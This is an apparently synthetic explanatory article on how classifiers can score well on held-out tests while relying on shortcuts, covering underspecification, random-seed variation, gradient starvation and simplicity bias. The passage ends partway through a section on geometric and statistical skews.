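# How a classifier can score well while learning the wrong thing, and how training-data diversity affects generalisation

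## What a classification score measures

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Engineers collect labelled examples and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels, so nobody writes out the rule the model uses. The engineers then measure the percentage of further examples on which the model's output matches the label, and most papers report this percentage.

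A high classification score does not show what the model has learned. If nearly all the cows in a model's training photographs stand on grass, a model that detects grass will score well on "cow" in similar photographs but may fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call this kind of rule a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). An obvious remedy is to train on more varied examples, including cows on beaches and in barns. Researchers disagree about how far this variety is enough and how much depends on the design of the model and its training.

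### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A classifier turns these into one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, has a separate weight for each pair of number and label. To score a label, it multiplies each number by its weight for that label, sums the products and adds a constant. A neural network stacks many such steps, with simple non-linear operations between them, and also ends in one score per label. Any classifier's mapping from inputs to labels is called its decision rule.

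Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, works through a photograph of a cat that a model must label as cat, frog or car. Under one setting of the weights, "cat" scores 3.2, one of the wrong labels scores 5.1 and the other −1.7, so the model predicts the wrong label. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score, which gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each result by the sum of all three. "Cat" gets a probability of 0.13, the leading wrong label 0.87 and the last roughly zero. The loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, so here it is −log(0.13) = 2.04. This is worse than the loss from giving all three labels equal probability, which would be log 3, or about 1.1.

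Training applies the same calculation to every labelled example and takes the average:

average training loss = (1/N) × Σ −log(probability of the correct label for example *i*)

An optimiser, usually some form of gradient descent, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower this average. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in the formula refers to cats, so if most of the cat photographs show a sofa, a change that raises the "cat" score whenever there is a sofa lowers the loss in the same way as a change that responds to ears and whiskers.

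Boots's *Evaluation*, another set of lecture slides, defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the number of test examples. Accuracy is cruder than loss, because an image with a probability of 0.51 on the correct label counts the same as one with 0.99. Like the loss, it depends only on the model's output and the label. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, introduces test error for a fixed classifier "without worrying about how it was obtained". The definition also doesn't depend on how the classifier gets from an image to an answer. Two models that give the same answers therefore have the same accuracy, even if one responds to the animal and the other to the furniture.

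### The held-out test and the benchmark

Accuracy on the training examples is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because the model can memorise them. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, deep networks can typically fit every training example perfectly, even in datasets of millions. Researchers therefore split their labelled examples at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. A test on unseen examples from the same source as the training data is called a held-out test. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

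*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out what such a test can support. The test measures the empirical error, which is the share of mistakes on this particular test set. Researchers use it to estimate the expected error, the share of mistakes the model would make over an unlimited supply of examples from the same distribution. For that inference to be justified, the model must be independent of the test data, the test examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is often the easiest to meet. With 10,000 test images, a classifier whose true accuracy is 90% will score within about 0.6 percentage points of that figure 95% of the time.

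All three conditions can hold while the model uses a shortcut, because they concern the distribution that the examples came from. This training distribution includes the way people collected the examples. If the collectors found their cows in meadows, the expected error is for cows in meadows.

A benchmark adds competition to the held-out test. Freiesleben and Zezulka list its parts as a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split, a metric and a public leaderboard. The American defence research agency DARPA established the format in the late 1980s. For two decades, researchers had promised machine vision and translation within years, and the agency had had no good way to check their progress. The format did at least spur progress. On ImageNet, a benchmark of web photographs in 1,000 classes, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. *The Emerging Science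 of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the rule for competitors as "Anything goes on the training set." Only the test score counts towards the ranking, so a leaderboard gives competitors no reason to prefer a model that answers for the right reasons over one that scores just as well for the wrong reasons.

ImageNet matters because its makers and users took the score as a measure of object recognition. The score measures that ability only to the extent that the test is hard to pass without it. People seldom care about a particular dataset's labels for their own sake, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lookup table would reproduce those labels just as well.

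The same problem arose in animal psychology in the early 1900s, when a horse named Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions for German audiences by tapping his hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. The questioner's face and posture tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when they reached it, which was when Hans stopped. More public performances would not have revealed this, because Hans would have kept scoring well as long as he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) use "Clever Hans behaviour" and "shortcut" as synonyms in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*.

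### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues built a small dataset that illustrates the problem. It has 4,000 training images, each with a single white shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Half the images show a star and half show a moon. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons are always in the top left or bottom right. A person asked to sort the images would go by shape, but position also sorts them perfectly, and so does the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.

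They then sort all conceivable decision rules into four sets, each of which contains the next. For the stars and moons the sets look like this:

| Set | A rule in this set but not in the next | What excludes that rule |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | "Star" whenever the image has a white pixel | Poor accuracy on the training images |
| Rules that fit the training data | A lookup table of the 4,000 training images | Errors on the held-out test |
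| Rules that also pass the held-out test | Position, or the number of white pixels | A test that varies position, or size |
| Intended rules | None: shape belongs here | |

A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails once an unintended cue, such as position or size, stops predicting the label. Exposing a shortcut requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples collected or constructed differently from the training data. Researchers call it underspecification when many different rules pass the held-out test equally well.

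Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on the 4,000 images. One was fully connected, with three layers of 1,024 units. Every pixel in such a network has its own weights, so it can easily express a position rule in which pixels in two of the quarters count towards "star" and pixels in the other two towards "moon". The network reached 100% accuracy in training and also did well on new images with the same arrangement. On 2,000 test images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere on the canvas, its accuracy was 51.0%, close to chance.

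The other network was convolutional. It applies the same small filters across the whole image and then averages the results over all positions, which discards most of the information about position. It scored 100% both in training and on the randomised images, which rules out position as the basis of its answers. The network did not necessarily use shape, however. An out-of-distribution test can rule out only the cues it varies, and this one moved the objects without resizing them, so a rule that counts white pixels could also have passed.

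### Overfitting, leakage and label error

A model can do well in development and badly in use for reasons other than a shortcut, and the remedies differ.

Overfitting means that a model has fitted accidents of its training examples. These accidents do not recur in fresh examples from the same source, so accuracy drops on the held-out test and the researcher can see the problem. A shortcut relies on a regularity that is present in the source, so fresh examples repeat it and the held-out score stays high. More data of the same kind is a reasonable response to overfitting, but it leaves a shortcut in place. If a model recognises cows by the meadows around them, more photographs of cows in meadows will not correct it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an invented example from lending, in which applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in sneakers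 tend to default. A model that approves loans by footwear could easily pass a held-out test on past applicants, but it would stop working soon after applicants learned of the rule and changed their shoes.

Data leakage is a fault in the experiment in which training uses information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. Suppose a hospital archive holds several X-rays of each patient, and a researcher splits it at random by image. Many patients then have images in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising those patients. Because the test data are not independent of the model, the score overstates accuracy even on new patients from the same hospital and the same machines. With a shortcut, the score is a sound estimate for that population and misleads only beyond it.

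The line between the two is not always sharp. A table for predicting yearly salary may include a column for monthly salary. A model that relies on that column will pass the held-out test and fail in use, much like a model that relies on a shortcut. The researcher can simply delete the column, because nobody will have the monthly figure when the real prediction is made, whereas the grass behind a cow will still be in the photograph.

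Label errors distort a classification score. If an annotator has labelled a wolf as a husky, a model that correctly predicts "wolf" loses a point on that image, while one that repeats the mistake gains a point. A label can also be one of several defensible answers. ImageNet gives each image a single label, although Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of its images have more than one plausible label. The ImageNet competition made some allowance for this by counting a prediction as correct if the official label was among the model's five best guesses, but Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule can give odd results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan count as correct, while standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier count as wrong, even if the picture shows that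 kind of dog sitting in a street.

### What "intended" refers to

The three outermost sets of rules have definitions that a computer can check, but the innermost set, the intended solution, does not. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer the difference between it and the shortcut from the training images of stars and moons. The intended rule is also not always the one a person would use. In medicine, they note, the aim may be to do better than human judgement.

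Steinmann and colleagues deliberately build this dependence into their definitions. The intended features are those input features that are relevant to solving the task in the way people want. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, however strong, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time on water than landbirds do. Others come from how the data was collected, as when every waterbird picture in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does.

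Their running example is a classifier that must separate waterbirds from landbirds. If the purpose is to identify the bird, the plumage is relevant and the water behind it is a spurious cue. The reverse is true if the purpose is to classify habitats, and a model that relied on the bird would then be taking a shortcut. The training data contains only images and labels, not a definition of a waterbird. If every waterbird in the data is on water and every landbird is on land, the labels are the same for either purpose. Only exceptions, such as a duck in a field, provide evidence of which purpose the collector had in mind.

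## Why a held-out test cannot tell the right rule from a wrong one

Even when a dataset contains exceptions, they may count against the intended rule. In a hypothetical example, a classifier must separate cows from camels in a set of photographs with equal numbers of each. Many of the animals are distant, half hidden or badly lit, so the visible shape indicates the right label only 90% of the time. The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, indicates the right label 95% of the time. The two cues are independent given the label, so a cow with a misleading outline is as likely to stand on grass as any other cow. These figures are enough to work out which rule a held-out test favours.

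### A background that beats the animal

In 10,000 photographs with these proportions, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Shape | Background | Cows | Camels | More common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow-like | Grass | 4,275 | 25 | Cow |
| Cow-like | Sand | 225 | 475 | Camel |
| Camel-like | Grass | 475 | 225 | Cow |
| Camel-like | Sand | 25 | 4,275 | Camel |

A rule is right most often when it gives the more common label in each row, and that label always matches the background. The background and the shape disagree in 1,400 photographs, of which the background is right in 950 and the shape in 450.

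Log-odds give the same result in a more general form. The odds of "cow" are the probability of a cow divided by the probability of a camel, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A positive value favours "cow" and a negative value favours "camel". When cues are independent given the label, Bayes' rule lets us add their contributions:

log-odds of "cow" = ln(0.5/0.5) ± ln(0.90/0.10) ± ln(0.95/0.05) = 0 ± ln 9 ± ln 19 = ±2.20 ± 2.94

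The shape contributes +2.20 if it is cow-like and −2.20 if it is camel-like. The background contributes +2.94 for grass and −2.94 for sand. For a cow-shaped animal on sand, the total is ln 9 − ln 19 = −0.75, which corresponds to a 68% probability of a camel. Since 2.20 is less than 2.94, the shape cannot change the sign of the total.

A model that minimises the average training loss would still use the shape to set its confidence, which is ideally 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they disagree. But the shape never changes the predicted label, so the most accurate rule uses only the background and scores 95%. A rule that uses only the shape scores 90%, and one that uses the shape for cow-like animals on sand and the background everywhere else scores 92.5%.

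At a zoo, where the ground under an animal has nothing to do with its species, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. If the link is reversed, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, its accuracy falls to 5%. The shape rule scores 90% in both cases because the animals look the same as before.

More photographs from the original source would not change this. On a held-out test of 10,000 images, the background rule leads by 5 points with a standard error of about 0.4. A million images would shrink the standard error to about 0.04, which would make the engineers more confident in choosing the wrong rule.

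Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, measured a real conflict of this kind, although their models predict a number instead of a class. The models use summary measurements of a mathematical function to estimate how often one search algorithm will beat another at finding the function's lowest point. In one experiment, both algorithms respond only to which of two points is lower, not to how much lower it is. Stretching the scale of the function's values therefore doesn't affect how often one algorithm beats the other, but it changes many of the measurements.

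A model that used all the measurements had an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test functions, so its predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in the outcome. On stretched functions its R² was 0.23. A model that used only the measurements unaffected by stretching had an R² of 0.45 on both. Anyone choosing between the two by their held-out scores on ordinary functions would have picked the model that did worse on the stretched functions.

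### When right and wrong rules tie

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues use the term "structural failure" for a conflict like the one between background and shape, in which the intended rule cannot reach the best held-out score because an unintended cue contains extra information about the label. They mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have decided what to mark using information that is not in the photograph, so a model can only get the best score on such photographs by using the ink.

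They argue that many failures have a different cause. In a typical perception task, the intended features are enough to recover the label with high certainty, so the intended rule can get a top score, but other rules get the same score.

Suppose the cow and camel photographs are slightly clearer, so that the shape, like the background, is right 95% of the time. The two cues then contribute equally to the log-odds and cancel whenever they disagree. Four rules tie at 95%: follow the shape, follow the background, answer "cow" if either cue indicates a cow, or answer "cow" only if both do. All four have the same expected score on a held-out test from the original source, however large the test is, but at the zoo the shape rule still scores 95%, the background rule 50% and each of the mixed rules 72.5%. Which rule training produces depends on chance and on factors such as how easily a network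 can learn each cue.

A formal definition needs three ingredients. Let P be the training distribution, F the set of decision rules that the chosen kind of model can express, and ℓ the loss on a single example. The risk of a rule *f* is its expected loss on examples from P:

R(*f*) = expected value of ℓ(*f*(x), y), for (x, y) from P

The near-optimal set, which D'Amour and colleagues write as F\*, contains the rules whose risk is about as low as possible. With an explicit tolerance ε, this is:

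F\* = { *f* in F : R(*f*) ≤ lowest risk in F + ε }

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F\*. This is harmful when those members behave differently on data from outside P. In the original example, if the loss is the error rate and ε is less than 5 percentage points, the shape rule is not in F\*. With the clearer photographs, both the shape rule and the background rule are in F\*. Whether a case counts as structural conflict or underspecification therefore depends partly on how small a difference in score the engineers care about.

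D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example of a tie in a simulated epidemic. Their standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β or D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet about 30% of the population would be infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, and under 5% at the peak of the second. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start. There was no structural conflict, since the simulated data came from exactly the model being fitted.

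### Fifty networks and their random seeds

When structural conflict makes the best-scoring rule wrong, every successful training run of the same model should go wrong in much the same way. With underspecification, many rules tie for the best score, so runs that differ only in some arbitrary detail may get the same held-out score but behave differently on other data.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this by changing the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, among other things. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image network, on ImageNet, each with a different seed. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the new initial weights.

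All the models then classified ImageNet test images corrupted at the strongest of five levels, and photographs from ObjectNet that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
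| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would typically differ by about half a point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on the ordinary held-out images was also little use for predicting which networks would do best on other images. Its correlations with accuracy on corrupted images were statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was somewhat more useful for ObjectNet, where the correlations were 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

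The seed accounts for only a small part of the damage, however. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's score by 56 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so all 50 networks lost heavily. Some of this shared loss must come from the missing detail in the images, and some may come from rules that every run learned. Varying the seed cannot reveal a bad rule if every run learns it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their method as a conservative one that samples a few members of F\* and leaves most of the set unexplored.

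D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random weights at the start of fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and they kept a fifth type for testing. The copies varied more on the fifth type than on the standard test in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. The fifth type had only 287 test images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but sampling error would not readily explain the difference in spread (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker. Accuracy on one skin type varied between copies somewhat more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), and the researchers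 call that analysis exploratory.

In a genetics example, D'Amour and colleagues could identify exactly why different predictors scored about the same. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so researchers often group them into clusters and use one variant to represent each cluster. Within the population that supplied the training data, almost any representative predicts about equally well. The team built 1,000 predictors from different choices of representative and trained them on predominantly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The predictors performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the team classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance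 in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relationship. The usual method of choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better on the non-British participants. These predictors were linear models, so underspecification does not require a deep network.

In a language experiment, researchers produced 100 models by varying the random seed in both pretraining, a model's initial training on general text, and fine-tuning. The models' accuracy at working out which noun a pronoun referred to ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers then used sentences in which gender was irrelevant to the answer, and measured how closely each model's errors correlated with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, which shows that the models all used the link between gender and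 occupation as a shortcut, but to very different degrees.

### How much of the spread is noise

Even two equally good models will rarely get the same score on a finite test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated this sampling noise from real differences in quality. Suppose that a share *e* of all training runs misclassifies a particular image. If each run's errors on different images are independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins, the noise in the test score has a variance of

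(1/*n*²) × Σ *e*(1 − *e*), summed over the *n* test images

The remaining variance, after a tiny correction for the size of the test set, estimates how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of images.

Jordan trained small networks on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. Real differences in accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so choosing the seed with the best score was almost useless.

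The runs differed more when the test images came from a different source. Across 1,000 runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test, 0.18 on ObjectNet and 0.26 on a set of sketches. This supports the main claim of D'Amour and colleagues and strengthens the part about equal held-out scores, since most of the small differences on the ordinary test were noise. Jordan's figure for ObjectNet is close to the 0.2 points that D'Amour and colleagues found with ResNet-50, so the 2.4 points for heavily pixelated images look like an extreme case.

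### Seed experiments on newer models

Recent experiments have found the same pattern in larger systems, sometimes with much bigger differences. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition system built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, using six seeds and 460 hours of clear recordings. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a separate collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best held-out result had the worst result. With an 8-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

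All of these runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the spread remained when the researchers disabled dropout. A larger, more varied training set of 960 hours reduced the seed's effect on differences between demographic groups but did not eliminate it.

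*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (2026) comes close to repeating the retinal experiment. Four runs of a model graded eye disease, and each run was scored on its agreement with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On familiar data the scores averaged 0.882, with a standard deviation of 0.009. On an outside dataset they averaged 0.410, with a standard deviation of 0.057, and the model detected between 16% and 35% of the patients who needed referral, depending on the seed. Four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the outside test had 1,744 images and the familiar one had 366, so a shortage of test images cannot explain the wider spread. The contrast was milder in *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* (2026), where five runs of a model traced growths in images of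 the bowel. The standard deviation of its overlap score was 0.005 to 0.006 on two familiar datasets and 0.014 to 0.020 on two others.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the source of such differences inside the models. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models received only a code for each city, not its coordinates. The training runs differed only in their seeds and ended with losses within 5% of each other.

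Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On held-out questions of the same kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Models with higher held-out scores tended to do better on the mixed questions (the correlation was 0.51), but many that scored well on the held-out questions still failed on the mixed ones.

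Yang and Park next tried to transfer the ability from one of the best models to two poor ones. They trained the poor models to reproduce the good model's internal activations, and kept training them to match these during fine-tuning. The poor models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs on the pretraining text instead left them near the bottom of the range. Evidently, two models can give very similar outputs on familiar text while differing internally in ways that affect a later task. The setting is artificial, but transferring activations also helped in two small public language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

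Greater size may reduce the problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that differently seeded models assigned to the next piece of text. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the next-word predictions of the two poor models in Yang and Park's experiment also moved closer to those of the good one, and the poor models did not improve as a result. The smaller spread in the 8-billion-parameter speech system is consistent with Fehlauer and colleagues' result, but three seeds will usually cover a narrower range than six. Pretraining a large language model many times is expensive, so direct evidence about the largest systems is hard to obtain.

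### When one model appears to beat another

Variation between seeds also affects claims that a new method is better than an old one. Researchers often train each method once and calculate the uncertainty by resampling the test examples, which leaves out the variation between training runs. In the speech experiment, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across seeds, while the usual 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

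Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the missing variation to a standard comparison of two medical-imaging models, A and B:

(standard error)² = (error from the finite test set)² + δ²(A) + δ²(B)

Here δ is the standard deviation of a method's score across seeds. A larger test set shrinks the first term but not the other two. If both values of δ are 1 percentage point, the standard error cannot fall below 1.4 points. A model that leads by 1 point then has about a 24% chance of being the worse method, even with an unlimited number of test images. In simulations with realistic test sets, Sanchez and colleagues found that a lead generally had to exceed 3 points before the chance of a false claim fell below 5%.

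Their value of 1 point is probably too high for large studies. It comes from experiments with 16 to 188 test cases, and Jordan's analysis implies that part of the spread in such small tests is sampling noise, which the formula's first term already includes. Sanchez and colleagues themselves expect less variation on larger test sets.

The problem can persist even with large datasets and averaging over several seeds. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* (2026) compared several versions of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, each an average of five networks with different seeds. The versions were indistinguishable on data from the original hospital. At outside hospitals, many of the differences were statistically significant and could easily have been credited to the extra inputs that some versions had in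 training. The researchers then re-formed the averages 100 times from different subsets of the seeds and compared the versions again on one of the outside datasets. The same version did better every time in only 4 of the 20 comparisons.

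## Why training settles on the easiest cue

Random seeds explain some of the differences between trained models, but training also consistently favours certain cues. Much of this bias arises because an example has almost no further effect on the weights once the model classifies it correctly and confidently. If an easy cue is enough to classify most examples this way, few remain that could move the weights towards a harder cue.

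### How one cue starves another

With only two labels, the loss on an example depends on a single number, the margin *m*, which is the correct label's score minus the other label's score. The softmax loss then simplifies to ln(1 + e^−m). The steepness of this function is the example's pull on the weights:

pull = 1/(1 + e^m)

When the margin *m* is 0, the model gives both labels equal probability and the pull is 0.50. The pull falls to 0.12 when *m* is 2 and to 0.02 when *m* is 4.

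Suppose a linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and receives two cues that both match the label in every example. The strong cue has a value of 3 for one label and −3 for the other, while the weak cue has values of 1 and −1. Training increases each weight in proportion to the size of its cue's values, so the strong cue's weight grows three times as fast. Its values are also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the margin, or nine-tenths of the total.

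With the weak cue alone, training would bring the margin to 4.0, a 98% probability for the correct label. The same amount of training with both cues brings the margin to 6.35, but the weak cue supplies only 0.63 of it. On an example that lacks the strong cue, the model therefore gives the correct label a probability of 65%. If the strong cue points to the wrong label, the margin is −5.1 and the model gives that label a probability of about 99%.

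Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a rare cue rather than a weak one. One cue appears in every example of a class and a second in only 10% of them. Neither appears in the other class, so either cue alone is enough to identify the class. If training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the common cue, it will be at most 72% confident about an example with only the rare one. If the rare cue appears in 1% of the class, the limit is 52%. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and assumes the two classes are well separated from the start.

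They also brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph in a set, then trained a standard deep network to tell the two animals apart. It scored 100% on test photographs altered the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than random guessing. They concluded that the network used only brightness. The low score shows that brightness dominated, but the network may also have learned something about the animals, since the natural brightness of an unaltered photograph could still have outweighed what it learned.

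Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the effect a formal definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two labels and two interacting features of unequal strength. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

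In a demonstration with points on a plane, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation all failed to bring back the curve.

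If confident predictions cause starvation, a penalty on large output scores should reduce it, because it keeps margins small so that examples continue to influence training. Pezeshki and colleagues tested such a penalty on classifying hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 94.6%, but its worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, here blond men) was 40.4%. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, which may account for part of the gain.

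Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence for starvation, because colour was the better predictor in the training data. The label depended on whether a digit was below 5, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Its colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. Even a learner without any bias towards easy cues would have relied on colour.

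### Simplicity bias

A cue can also be easy to learn because a simple boundary is enough to separate the classes with it. Training tends to find simple rules, and many researchers have credited this tendency, called simplicity bias, for how well neural networks do on unseen examples. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong the bias is when a simple feature and a complex one are equally predictive.

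They measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. If one class has only positive values of a feature and the other only negative values, a single cut at zero separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands of values, separating them takes four cuts. In some of their artificial datasets, one feature needed one cut and the other 49 needed four each. Each feature alone was enough to predict the label perfectly.

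Shah and colleagues also built a version from images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, and a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. They used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. To find out which half a network used, they shuffled one half among the test images, so that it was unrelated to the label, and left the other half unchanged. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the two classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

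Shuffling the digits lowered the result to 0.5, while shuffling the photographs left it at 1.0 and the networks' scores essentially unchanged. The networks had relied entirely on the digit, although the vehicle was equally reliable. Tests on the artificial data gave the same result across several architectures and optimisers.

In another artificial dataset, the researchers added noise to the simple feature, so that a rule using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. Unlike most shortcuts, this one would lower the score on a held-out test. Combining several networks or training on deliberately perturbed examples did not reliably remove the bias.

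These experiments depend on knowing in advance what the features are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody can count the cuts a classifier would need to use an animal's outline in an ordinary photograph, and calling a cue simple only because networks learn it first would be circular.

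### Geometric and statistical skews

In the experiments so far, the unintended cue had some advantage: it was stronger, more common, simpler or a better predictor. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, designed tasks in which a classifier should easily learn to use the intended feature instead of the spurious cue. A linear boundary on the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. The spurious cue takes only two values and matches the label only most of the time.

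In the smallest such task, each cue is a single number. Suppose the intended cue is 1 for one label and −1 for the other, and the spurious cue takes the same values but agrees with the label in only 95% of examples. With enough training, gradient descent on the logistic loss brings a linear classifier towards the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes and, in this task, ignores the spurious cue completely. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute reliance on spurious cues in more complex tasks to two kinds of imbalance in the data.

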